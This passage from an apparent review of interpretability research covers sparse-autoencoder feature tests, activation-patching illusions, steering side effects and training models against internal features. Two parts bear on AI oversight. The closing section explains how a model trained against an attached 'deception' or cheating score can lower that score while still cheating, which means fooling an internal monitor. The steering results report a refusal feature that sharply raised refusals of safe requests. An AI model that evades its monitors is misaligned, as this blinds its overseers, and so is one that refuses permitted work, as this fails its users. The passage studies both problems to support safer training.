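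A separate experiment on the known-entity feature is more conclusive. It used pairs of questions that referred to the same entity by a common name or a rarer one, such as "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and the same question with "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, the model was right 11.2 points more often when the question used the common name, and the feature was also more active. Che and Li then copied the entire residual stream vector from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt, at the feature's own layer and token. This raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so nearly everything that made the difference was present at that location. Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6). The narrow interval makes a sizeable effect unlikely, and the success of the full copy means that they weren't editing the wrong place.

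*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) provides some independent support for the gap between strong and natural pushes. The researchers asked whether steering with average activations puts a model into the state it would naturally be in when doing a task. When they shrank the push to the size of the natural difference between two inputs, it had very little effect.

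### Features and directions that score well

If nothing ever scored well on these tests, low scores would mean little. Che and Li therefore tried a direction for refusal, a behaviour that Arditi and colleagues had earlier linked to a single direction in the residual stream. They fitted it on pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. For a direction $\mathbf{v}$, the edit gives the activation a chosen amount $q$ of that direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone:

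$$\mathbf{r}' = \mathbf{r} + \frac{(q - \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}$$

With $q$ set to the average for refusal prompts, editing one token at one layer raised refusal by 29 points on 100 held-out prompts (interval 18 to 39). A natural value at a single token can therefore have a large effect.

The highest scores came from a group of features for subject–verb agreement. In this task, Pythia-70M, a very small open model, has to give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The nurse", and the reverse after "The nurses". Marks and colleagues had labelled SAE features involved in this choice, and Che and Li treated 147 of them, from six places in the residual stream, as one set. The published test sentences reused nouns from the labelling stage, so Che and Li wrote new sentences, which gave 232 pairs.

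They measured the model's raw score for the singular verb minus its score for the plural verb. This averaged −3.21 after plural subjects and 4.10 after singular ones. Installing the singular values after plural subjects raised it from −3.21 to 3.71, so the ratio is

$$\frac{3.71 - (-3.21)}{4.10 - (-3.21)} \approx 0.95.$$

Removal also scored 0.95, and rescue scored 0.88. In a related test that used average values, random sets with as many features as the agreement set moved the score by at most 0.65, although the agreement set's edits were only about twice as large as theirs.

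The comparison with the entity features isn't entirely fair, since it sets 147 features in six places against one feature in one place. Grammatical number is also much simpler than deciding whether to admit ignorance. But the comparison is a good reason to test a group of related features before concluding that a model doesn't use what an SAE has found.

### When installation and removal disagree

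The entity features might have scored poorly because the SAE captured familiarity badly, even if the model relies on familiarity. To check this, Che and Li also computed a difference of means between known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B and in the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

| What they tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement set (Pythia) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction (Llama) | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
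| Known–unknown direction (Gemma) | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity feature (Gemma) | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-entity feature (Gemma) | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

In Llama, installing the feature raised abstention on known entities from 30% to 70%, close to the 75% for unknown entities, but removing the feature lowered abstention on unknown entities only to 72%. In Gemma, removing the feature lowered abstention on unknown entities from 58% to 41%, while installing it raised abstention on known entities only from 30% to 38%.

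Such opposite patterns can arise if abstention depends on two signals, $z$ and $w$, and a researcher edits only $z$. Suppose both signals are 0 for known entities and 1 for unknown ones. If either signal is enough to cause abstention, the behaviour is $\max(z, w)$. Setting $z$ to 1 for a known entity then causes abstention, but setting it to 0 for an unknown entity changes nothing because $w$ is still 1. If the model needs both signals, the behaviour is $\min(z, w)$. Setting $z$ to 1 for a known entity then changes nothing because $w$ is still 0, but setting it to 0 for an unknown entity stops the abstention.

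Rescue can detect a feature that has a backup. After an edit sets both signals to 0, restoring $z$ brings abstention back if either signal is enough, but not if both are required. A feature with a backup therefore scores 0 on removal and 1 on rescue, which is why Che and Li use the larger score as their measure of use. Llama looks roughly like the model with a backup, and Gemma like the model that requires both signals, but Llama's rescue ratio was only 0.26.

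In Gemma, removing the difference-of-means direction eliminated 61% of the natural contrast on the same 148 pairs, while removing the unknown-entity SAE feature at the same layer and token eliminated 7%. Gemma seems to rely on something that distinguishes known from unknown entities, but the feature named for that distinction captures very little of it.

### Writing a value into the model

"Set the feature to 8" doesn't fully specify an edit. The simplest way to raise a feature from 3 to 8 is to add 5 times its decoder direction, but the encoder's score then rises by $5\,(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$. For the unknown-entity feature, $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ is about 0.28, so the score would reach about 4.4 instead of 8. Che and Li therefore added about 3.5 times as much of the decoder direction. This gives the feature a better chance of scoring well, so too weak an edit can't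 explain its low scores.

Editing many features at once is harder to get right, because each decoder direction also affects the encoder values of other features. Che and Li compared two methods on the agreement set. The *decoder update* adds the requested changes along the decoder directions and accepts some error. The *encoder-constrained update* searches for a change to the residual stream that makes the encoder's output match the requested values almost exactly.

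The more exact method reproduced the behaviour less well than the decoder update on two measures. Its installation ratio was 0.80, against 0.95 for the decoder update, and its rescue ratio was 0.56, against 0.88. Removal was about the same with both. The results differ because later layers read the residual stream, not the encoder's output, and the two methods change that stream differently. Counting only which verb the model preferred would have missed this difference, since both methods got about 99% of the pairs right. They differed in how strongly the model preferred that verb.

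Setting a feature to a value it takes on real prompts also doesn't make the whole activation one that a prompt could produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves, under some technical assumptions, that a steered residual stream almost surely matches no state that any prompt produces. A model accepts only finitely many prompts up to its maximum length, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. A steering vector has zero probability of moving one of these points exactly onto another. Even if someone builds a vector to force a match at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next.

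They also tried this on three models with around a billion parameters or fewer. An algorithm that recovered prompts from ordinary activations failed on steered ones at the first token. When the researchers forced it to pick the nearest token each time, it mostly returned the original prompt.

The theorem covers only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. It therefore can't be used to distinguish small edits from large ones. A push a thousand times smaller than the feature's usual variation would leave the model in a state just as unreachable as a push twice the length of the residual stream vector. But the theorem does rule out defending an installation test by saying that the edited model is in exactly the state some other text would have caused. Che and Li accept this limitation and claim only that the feature's value is natural.

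### Directions that pass without carrying the signal

High ratios can mislead as well. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe an illusion in activation patching, the general technique of copying activations from one run of a model into another. Their simplest example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

$$\mathbf{h} = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

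The network copies its input to its output through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also holds the input but does not affect the output. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0.

Now take the direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the unit that the output ignores with the one that is always 0. Suppose the network runs on $x = 1$, and a researcher gives it the value along $\mathbf{v}$ from a run on $x = 5$. That value is $5/\sqrt{2}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the edit adds $4/\sqrt{2}$ times $\mathbf{v}$:

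$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3, 2, 1), \qquad y = 2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output is exactly what the network would give for $x = 5$, though the edit did not act on $h_3$. The two runs differed in $h_1$ because their inputs differed, and the edit added half of that difference to $h_2$. The installation and removal ratios would both be 1, even though every value along $\mathbf{v}$ was natural. Rescue would also score 1 if the earlier edit changed the input.

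The example may depend on how we describe the hidden units, since Makelov and colleagues concede that after a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, $\mathbf{v}$ takes over the role of $h_3$. Their evidence from a real model, OpenAI's early GPT-2 Small, matters more. Given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then gives some milk to someone, the model correctly supplies "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The researchers searched one feed-forward layer for a direction that would reverse the model's preference between the two names. Patching along the best direction reduced the preference for the right name by 47%, but patching the whole layer slightly *increased* it, which is a warning sign because the layer includes that direction.

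The illusion is easy to produce there because the layer has 3,072 hidden units and writes its result into only 768 numbers. At least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space therefore have no effect on anything later. To test for the illusion, the researcher deletes the part of the direction that later weights ignore and repeats the patch. In the feed-forward layer the effect fell from 47% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed a similar test, with its effect falling only from 141% to 128%. (Above 100%, the average preference switches to the wrong name.)

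Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, and Che and Li made all their edits there. The risk is also probably lower for an SAE feature, which is trained without regard to the model's output, than for a direction optimised to change that output. Searching many SAE features for the one with the biggest effect brings back some of that risk.

A similar mismatch appears when researchers edit a model's weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J could correctly recall, such as the city the Space Needle is in. They used causal tracing to find where the model stored each fact. They added noise to the name in the prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations at a few layers and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. They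 then edited the weights at different layers to change the fact.

The tracing results didn't predict which edits succeeded, though they should have if facts were easiest to change where the model stores them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason may be that the editing method worked more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little left to predict. But the result held for other editing methods too.

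Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that the usual weight edit is nearly equivalent to a patch along one direction, so it can also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Causal tracing may still be right about where facts are. For features, these results mean that a low score for use is no reason to give up a feature that steers well, if someone only wants it for steering.

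### Why a feature that matters can score low

Removing a feature can have little effect even when the model relies on it, because later parts of the model can make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they switched off one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect across several model families when researchers switch off single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, though on some prompts it more than made up for the loss.

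Compensation doesn't require a dedicated backup. In GPT-2 Small, three heads copy the name "Mary" to the output in the sentence about the milk. *Copy Suppression* (2023) finds that when those heads are off, two later heads account for 39% of the compensation. These two normally suppress names that earlier heads have promoted. With the three heads off, "Mary" is promoted less, so the later heads suppress it less, which restores some of the lost score.

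Suppose a feature adds 10 points to the abstention rate, and removing it triggers 7 points of compensation. The removal test would then show an effect of only 3 points, understating the feature's contribution by 70%. Che and Li suggest that something similar could partly explain Llama's low removal score and the weak rescue in both models, but they haven't tested this.

Layers may counteract each other even when nobody edits anything. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Gemma and Llama 3, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The cosine between the contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. They propose this as a reason steering needs such extreme values.

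An average of −0.2 doesn't explain that by itself, because if two layers add vectors of equal length, the later one cancels only about a fifth of the earlier one. But Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others, so a particular feature could be almost entirely cancelled. If the next layer also cancels the feature's value on unedited text, a low score correctly indicates that the model doesn't depend on the feature much. If it cancels the installed value only because that value doesn't fit the rest of the prompt, the installation test underestimates how much the model depends on the feature.

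Where a researcher edits can matter just as much. In Che and Li's experiment, removing the refusal direction at one token in one layer lowered refusal by 6 points, but removing it at every layer and token lowered it by 45. In a more extreme case, Shih and colleagues replaced the *entire* activation at one layer. This moved the model less than 2% as far towards the target answer as replacing the activations at all the remaining layers did, so no single feature at that layer could have looked important.

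It therefore makes sense to copy the full activation before testing the feature. If copying the full activation reproduces the behaviour but copying only the feature's value doesn't, as with the rare and common names, the feature carries little of what matters for the behaviour at that location. If copying the full activation has no effect either, the researcher has learned something about the location but almost nothing about the feature. A low score for one feature also isn't evidence about other features with the same label, or about a concept that the model spreads over many directions.

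### How strong a causal claim the evidence allows

Much of the confusion comes from how people describe their results. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues for stricter causal language and sorts claims using a "ladder" from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association. If a layer's activations predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. The middle rung is intervention. If editing the activations changes refusal, the researcher can say that the edit has this effect on prompts like the ones tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. The top rung is a counterfactual about one case, such as whether the model would have refused a given prompt if the activation had been different.

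Detection tests are on the lowest rung of this ladder. Steering, installation, removal and rescue are on the middle rung because their results are averages over prompts. The statement "the model declined this question because of this feature" belongs on the top rung. Researchers can rerun the same prompt with one thing changed, which doctors cannot do with a patient, but Joshi and colleagues point out that the answer depends on what else is held fixed. In the compensation example, removing the feature lowers abstention by 10 points if the later components stay as they were, and by 3 points if they are free to react. Anyone who says that the model "needs" the feature therefore has to specify whether the later components are held fixed.

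Joshi and colleagues also compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them, and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attributed this more to the field's loose vocabulary than to unreliable findings. For example, "encodes" can mean either that a researcher can read the concept from the activations or that the model computes with it, so the count depends on how the annotators interpreted such words.

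In *Position*, another paper on causal claims in interpretability, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to list the assumptions that connect an experiment to its conclusion. They write, "Validation is not identification." A successful steering test, for example, shows that a direction can affect the output, but it relies on the SAE's features being the units the model works with. Lin and Liu ask researchers to test at least one such assumption and to say how their conclusions would change if it were false.

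They report that none of the 30 papers they audited has a section on these assumptions. But the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. A smaller audit that also searched the main text of ten papers provides better evidence. It found no such section either, though six of the ten discussed some of their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose those ten papers deliberately and had only one person code them, so the result can't show how common the problem is across the field.

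## Measuring what else the edit changes

Someone who only wants to steer a model doesn't need proof that the model uses the feature, but does need to know what else the edit changes. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified a feature that made a small model refuse dangerous requests, and the model's score on school mathematics fell by more than half.

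### Why one edit changes many things

One cause is overlap. Feature directions are only almost perpendicular, so a push along one is also a small push along many others. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, approximates the effect of a small push of strength $\alpha$ on some later feature $j$ as

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,\mathbf{g}_j \cdot \mathbf{d},$$

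where $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction of the edit and $\mathbf{g}_j$ is the direction in which feature $j$ rises fastest. Every later feature moves unless its $\mathbf{g}_j$ is exactly perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}$. Most of these movements are very small, but thousands happen at once. A model can learn to ignore such weak signals at the strengths that occur in text, and a push ten times stronger makes all of them ten times larger.

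Side effects can also come from what the model normally does with a feature. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on the name of a month only when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". When they amplified it, the model wrote the digits of years. A cleaner SAE probably wouldn't prevent this, because a year usually comes next in a date.

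The third cause is the size of the edit. Training exposed the later layers only to activations that text produces, so it did not prepare them for a very large edit. The output usually becomes repetitive and then turns into gibberish, whatever the feature represents.

### Sweeping the strength

To test for side effects, the tester steers the model at a range of strengths, from zero to well past the point where the text breaks down. At each strength, they measure the intended effect, the fluency of the text and the model's general ability, and plot them together.

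An open attempt to repeat Golden Gate Claude with the Eiffel Tower shows why testing one strength isn't enough. The project used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a feature from layer 15 whose highest recorded activation was 4.77. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. But when asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

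Only a narrow range of strengths was useful in a sweep over 50 prompts, scored on AxBench's three ratings from 0 to 2. The model began to mention the tower when the added vector was about half as long as a typical activation at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's recorded maximum. At the best strength, the average ratings were about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency. At higher strengths, the model wrote the letter E over and over, and even the concept rating fell.

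How a tester combines the ratings matters a lot. The unsteered model scores about 0, 2 and 2, which averages 1.33, while the best steered model averages 1.08. A tester who maximised the plain average would therefore choose not to steer. The harmonic mean avoids this because it gives zero to any answer that never mentions the tower.

Averaging each rating separately can also make steering look better than it is. On 400 prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, and the harmonic mean of those averages is 1.0. But when the harmonic mean was calculated for each answer and then averaged, the result was only 0.44. An answer's harmonic mean is either zero or at least 1, so at least 56% of the answers must have received a zero on one or more ratings. Often the answers that mentioned the tower weren't readable. A system prompt that told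 the model to mention the tower scored 1.67.

The project got better results by clamping the feature instead of adding to it, making the model's choice of words less random, and penalising tokens it had already used. Steering eight features in four layers was barely better than steering one. The repetition penalty reduces repetition without fixing its cause, so a tester who uses it should also apply it to the unsteered model. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a forum post comparing prompting with Goodfire's steering method Auto Steer, also finds that loss of coherence is a major problem.

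The useful steering strength here was about twice the feature's maximum activation, compared with ten times for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Multiples of the maximum are a poor basis for comparing models, so reporting the strength as a fraction of the residual stream vector's length is more informative.

### Concepts that should stay put

An edit can change more than general ability. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity: an edit should preserve fluency and unrelated abilities, preserve behaviours closely related to the target, and still preserve those related behaviours on unfamiliar kinds of input. Their case study is steering a model to stop refusing harmless requests. The related behaviour to check is whether the model still refuses harmful ones, including those in a form the tester didn't use for tuning.

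Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) shows that a test of general ability can miss much of what steering changes. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed little between −5 and 5, a range they called the "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside it.

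Within this range, though, the features still changed things that their names didn't suggest. As the strength of a "gender bias awareness" feature rose from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score rose by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A label that describes a topic doesn't give the direction of the effect, so the feature can increase gender bias even though its name might suggest a reduction. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%.

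Some of these changes may come from the concept rather than the edit. People who write against abortion may also tend to write against immigration, so a model that learned from their texts could shift on both topics whether it is steered or prompted to oppose abortion. Anthropic found preliminary evidence for this when prompts written to shift the answers on abortion and immigration had off-target effects comparable to those of steering. A tester can check for this by finding a prompt that produces the same intended effect as the edit and measuring the same related concepts under it.

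The results were more encouraging for two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", which tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested. At a strength of 5, the "multiple perspectives" feature reduced the age bias score by 17% and the overall score by about 3%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias questions. Those figures may be inflated, because the two features stood out among 29 candidates in a noisy evaluation with ten sampled answers per question.

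A bias score can also drop for a reason other than the intended one. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. This difference wasn't visible in the aggregate scores, so the tester needs to check how often each kind of answer occurs.

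Showing that something didn't change takes more data than many testers expect. Suppose that, on a set of 100 questions, steering makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. The measured change in accuracy is zero, but its standard error is $\sqrt{20}/100 \approx 4.5$ points, so the 95% confidence interval includes a loss of almost 9 points. With 2,000 questions and the same rate of change, the interval shrinks to about 2 points either way. A finding of "no significant loss" is therefore uninformative without the interval.

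### A refusal feature and its price

O'Brien and colleagues worked with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and an SAE with 24,576 features on its sixth layer. They found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of the model's refusal to write a manual on making Molotov cocktails. They then amplified candidates on 250 other prompts and kept the feature that increased refusals most consistently.

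The results for two clamping values, and for a system prompt that told the model to consider safety first, were:

| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

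Raising the steering value from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe requests by only 5 points but lowered the knowledge score by 23 points and the mathematics score by 34, so the sweep needs small steps. The feature also didn't make the model better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. The gap between the two refusal rates was 52 points without steering, 50 at a value of 10 and 28 at 12. The feature seems to have made the model more likely to refuse in general.

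O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers and added the SAE's reconstruction error back, so neither refusals nor that error can explain the lost ability. On MMLU, the steered model picked option C far more often than any other and scored 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

To see whether the damage was specific to refusal, they amplified a feature that made the model talk about Western philosophy. This could lower the benchmark scores even more. It also made the model invent facts, including that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The loss of ability therefore doesn't seem to be specific to the refusal feature. A random push of the same length would help to show how much of the damage comes from size alone. Steering at an early layer may also have increased the damage, if features there mostly capture the input and need a large push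 to affect the output, as Arad and colleagues found in Gemma.

The trade-off also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where, as in Phi-3, steering with a refusal feature had a cost to accuracy. It raised refusals of unsafe requests from 60% to 80% and cut MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%. As one remedy, O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as possibly unsafe. This would leave most ordinary questions unaffected, but the method's side effects would then include the classifier's mistakes.

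### Building a cleaner vector

Chalnev and colleagues use an SAE to measure side effects instead of using it to steer. They have the steered model write 896 short texts, have the unsteered model do the same, and run both sets back through the model and the SAE. The effect of the edit is the difference in average feature values:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(\mathbf{x})] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(\mathbf{x})]$$

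Measuring the edit's effect on other SAE features reveals changes that nobody thought to look for, such as the month feature's effect on years. It can only reveal changes that the SAE has features for, and some of those features are hard to interpret. For example, the month feature had its largest effect on a feature that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear pattern.

They measured $\mathbf{y}$ for 50,000 different vectors and fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects of any steering vector $\mathbf{x}$:

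$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{x}M + \mathbf{b}$$

The column $M_j$ is the direction that raises feature $j$ fastest. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ holds the part of the prediction that is the same for every steering vector, so it captures what almost any push does to the text. SAE-Targeted Steering combines them, with $\lambda = 1$:

$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \lambda\,\frac{M\mathbf{b}}{\|M\mathbf{b}\|}$$

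The subtracted part points towards the generic changes, so removing it should leave more of the intended effect. But the formula has no separate term for a particular neighbouring concept, so if nearly the same directions produce wedding texts and love stories, a vector for one will still produce the other.

The researchers tested nine topics in Gemma 2 2B and multiplied a score for the topic by a score for coherence, each between 0 and 1. At the best strength for each method, the new vectors averaged 0.36, differences of means 0.22 and plain SAE features 0.13. The new vectors scored highest on seven topics. On London they reached 0.54, against 0.01 for the SAE feature, and 0.54 is close to the ceiling because the unsteered model's coherence score was only 0.64. At much higher strengths, the texts narrowed to fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. Each text was only 32 tokens long,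 so its coherence score is weak evidence of whether the model can still do arithmetic.

Another way to clean a vector is to remove its overlap with a direction that should stay fixed. *Revis* (2026) does this in models that describe images. In these models, an ordinary vector meant to reduce invented objects made performance collapse at high strengths, which *Revis* attributes to overlap with the model's expectations about language. Making the vector perpendicular to the direction for those expectations reduced invented objects while preserving general reasoning. To use this method, researchers must know which overlap causes the problem, and the measurement by Chalnev and colleagues could help them find it.

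### Predicting trouble before steering

A full sweep for every candidate feature takes a lot of compute, so Duan asks whether statistics that are easier to compute can predict which features will steer cleanly. Duan studies 300 SAE features in each of four models and defines two things to predict.

*Effect stability* measures whether the edit changes the output in the same way in different contexts. If $\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_i$ is the change in the model's raw token scores in context $i$, and $\overline{\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}}$ is the average change over $n$ contexts, then

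$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\!\left(\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_i,\ \overline{\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}}\right).$$

A second version takes the absolute value of each cosine, so it doesn't penalise a feature whose effect reverses in some contexts. *Collateral spread* measures how many other features change. Duan counts the features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, then divides the average count by the average length of $\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_i$ so that a feature isn't penalised just for having a strong effect.

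The predictors can be computed without steering. They include the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors, how often it is active together with other features, how strongly its decoder direction acts on the output vocabulary (its "direct-logit footprint"), and the average overlap between its decoder direction and its nearest neighbours ("decoder crowding"). Duan fitted a regression to some features and tested it on the rest. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured values for stability and for the plain count of moved features. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking.

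| Model | Stability | Features moved | What selection improved on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | stability and collateral spread |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | stability |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | collateral spread |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | collateral spread, slightly |

In all four models, these predictions beat ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active, but no single statistic worked best in every model. The best predictor of how many features would move was crowding in GPT-2 and the direct-logit footprint in Pythia and Llama, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.47. In Gemma, the strongest correlation was between the encoder vector's length and stability (0.35). After Duan adjusted for the size of the effect and the feature's natural activation, the stability predictions still held in every model except Gemma.

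To test selection, Duan used the regression to rank held-out features from cleanest to messiest, then steered with the 25 to 32 cleanest and messiest. In Llama, the predicted-clean features had about a quarter less collateral spread than the messy ones (0.21 against 0.28) but weren't reliably more stable. In Gemma, the reduction in spread was only 4%. With a larger SAE for the same Llama model, the statistics still predicted side effects, but selecting features by them helped less.

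The main limitation is that few people would steer with edits this weak. Duan added each decoder direction with $\alpha = 1$ at a single token, while Chalnev and colleagues tried strengths above 160 at the same layer of the same Gemma model. In the three smaller models, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, averaged 0.007 or less between the steered and unsteered predictions. By a standard inequality, such an edit shifts at most about 6% of the probability between tokens. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral spread had already faded at $\alpha = 2$, although the advantage in stability remained.

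Collateral spread also counts every feature that moves, including those that should. For example, a good "wedding" edit should move features for brides and cakes. The predictions may help someone choose which twenty features to sweep first, but they can't replace the sweep.

### Steering the output language

Language is a good target for steering because the language of a text is easy to recognise and a model can express almost anything in it. *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,000 sentences in six languages through two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and looked for features that were more active in one language than in the others. It set the steering strength to that difference in activity, so the edit was about as large as the natural change from one language to another.

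They then asked for a translation of an English sentence without naming the target language, and steered the model towards German, Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese. On average, 92% of the outputs were in the intended language, compared with about 97% when the prompt named the language. The steering figure is probably a little high, because they chose the best feature for each language using results from the same task.

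Steering produced lower BLEU scores than prompting. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, and the average over the models and languages was about 12 with steering and 32 with prompting. Most of the steered translations were largely correct, but the model failed to stop after them and added meaningless text, which lowered the score. Halving the steering strength sharply reduced both the BLEU score and the share of outputs in the right language.

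Zwirner and colleagues also asked Llama questions in English that it had to answer in another language. It answered in Spanish 80% of the time with steering and 29% with prompting. Of those Spanish answers, 55% were correct with steering and 62% with prompting, but this difference could easily be due to chance because prompting produced only 29 answers in Spanish. With both methods, 95% of answers were in Spanish, and 67% of those were correct.

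## What happens when a model is trained against the feature

Steering affects a model only while it is applied, whereas training changes the model's weights permanently. A developer who wants a model to lie less can add a feature's score to the training objective, so the model loses reward whenever its "deception" feature is active. This relies on the feature more heavily than steering does, because every update pushes towards a lower score, whether or not the model lies less.

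### Where the score comes from

The developer has to decide which model supplies the activations for the score and what training may do with the result. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compare three arrangements:

- *Frozen copy*: the model in training writes an answer, and a separate model whose weights never change reads it and supplies the activations.
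- *Detached score*: the activations come from the model in training, but each update treats the score as a fixed number, like a mark from an outside examiner.
- *Attached score*: the activations come from the model in training, and gradient descent also works out how to change the weights so that the same answer would score lower.

Let $\omega$ be the average cost that the feature adds to training. With an attached score, its gradient has two terms:

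$$\nabla_\theta\,\omega = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\rho(z_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\rho'(z_t)\,\nabla_\theta z_t\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $\tau$ to the prompt $x$, and $z_t$ is the feature's score at token $t$. The function $\rho$ turns a score into a penalty, $\rho'$ is its slope, and $\gamma$ can discount later tokens. Training moves the weights against this gradient. The first term rewards the model for switching to answers with a lower penalty. The second rewards it for lowering an answer's score without changing the words, and is present only when the score is attached.

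Suppose a model chooses between two answers and cheats half the time. The cheating answer gets a penalty of 3 and the honest one a penalty of 1, so the average penalty is 2. Training can lower the average to 1 by making the model stop cheating. With an attached score, training can also lower it to 1 by changing the activations until the cheating answer's penalty is 1 too, while the model cheats as often as before. A developer who watches only the average penalty can't tell which happened.

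A frozen copy of the model always gives the same text the same score, so training can't change the scoring. Detaching the score stops gradients from flowing through it, but every update still changes the model's weights, so the score for the same text can drift.

A frozen copy is easy to confuse with a frozen *probe*, whose weights stay fixed but which may still be applied to the model being trained.

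### Rewards from a frozen copy

Goodfire used a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B on LongFact++, about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Checking every claim by web search is slow and expensive, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check one set of answers and trained probes to predict its verdicts.

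One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. These grades don't measure other aspects of the text's quality, so the reward multiplies the grade by two ratings from a judge model, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. An unreadable correction therefore gets very little reward, even if the probe grades it highly.

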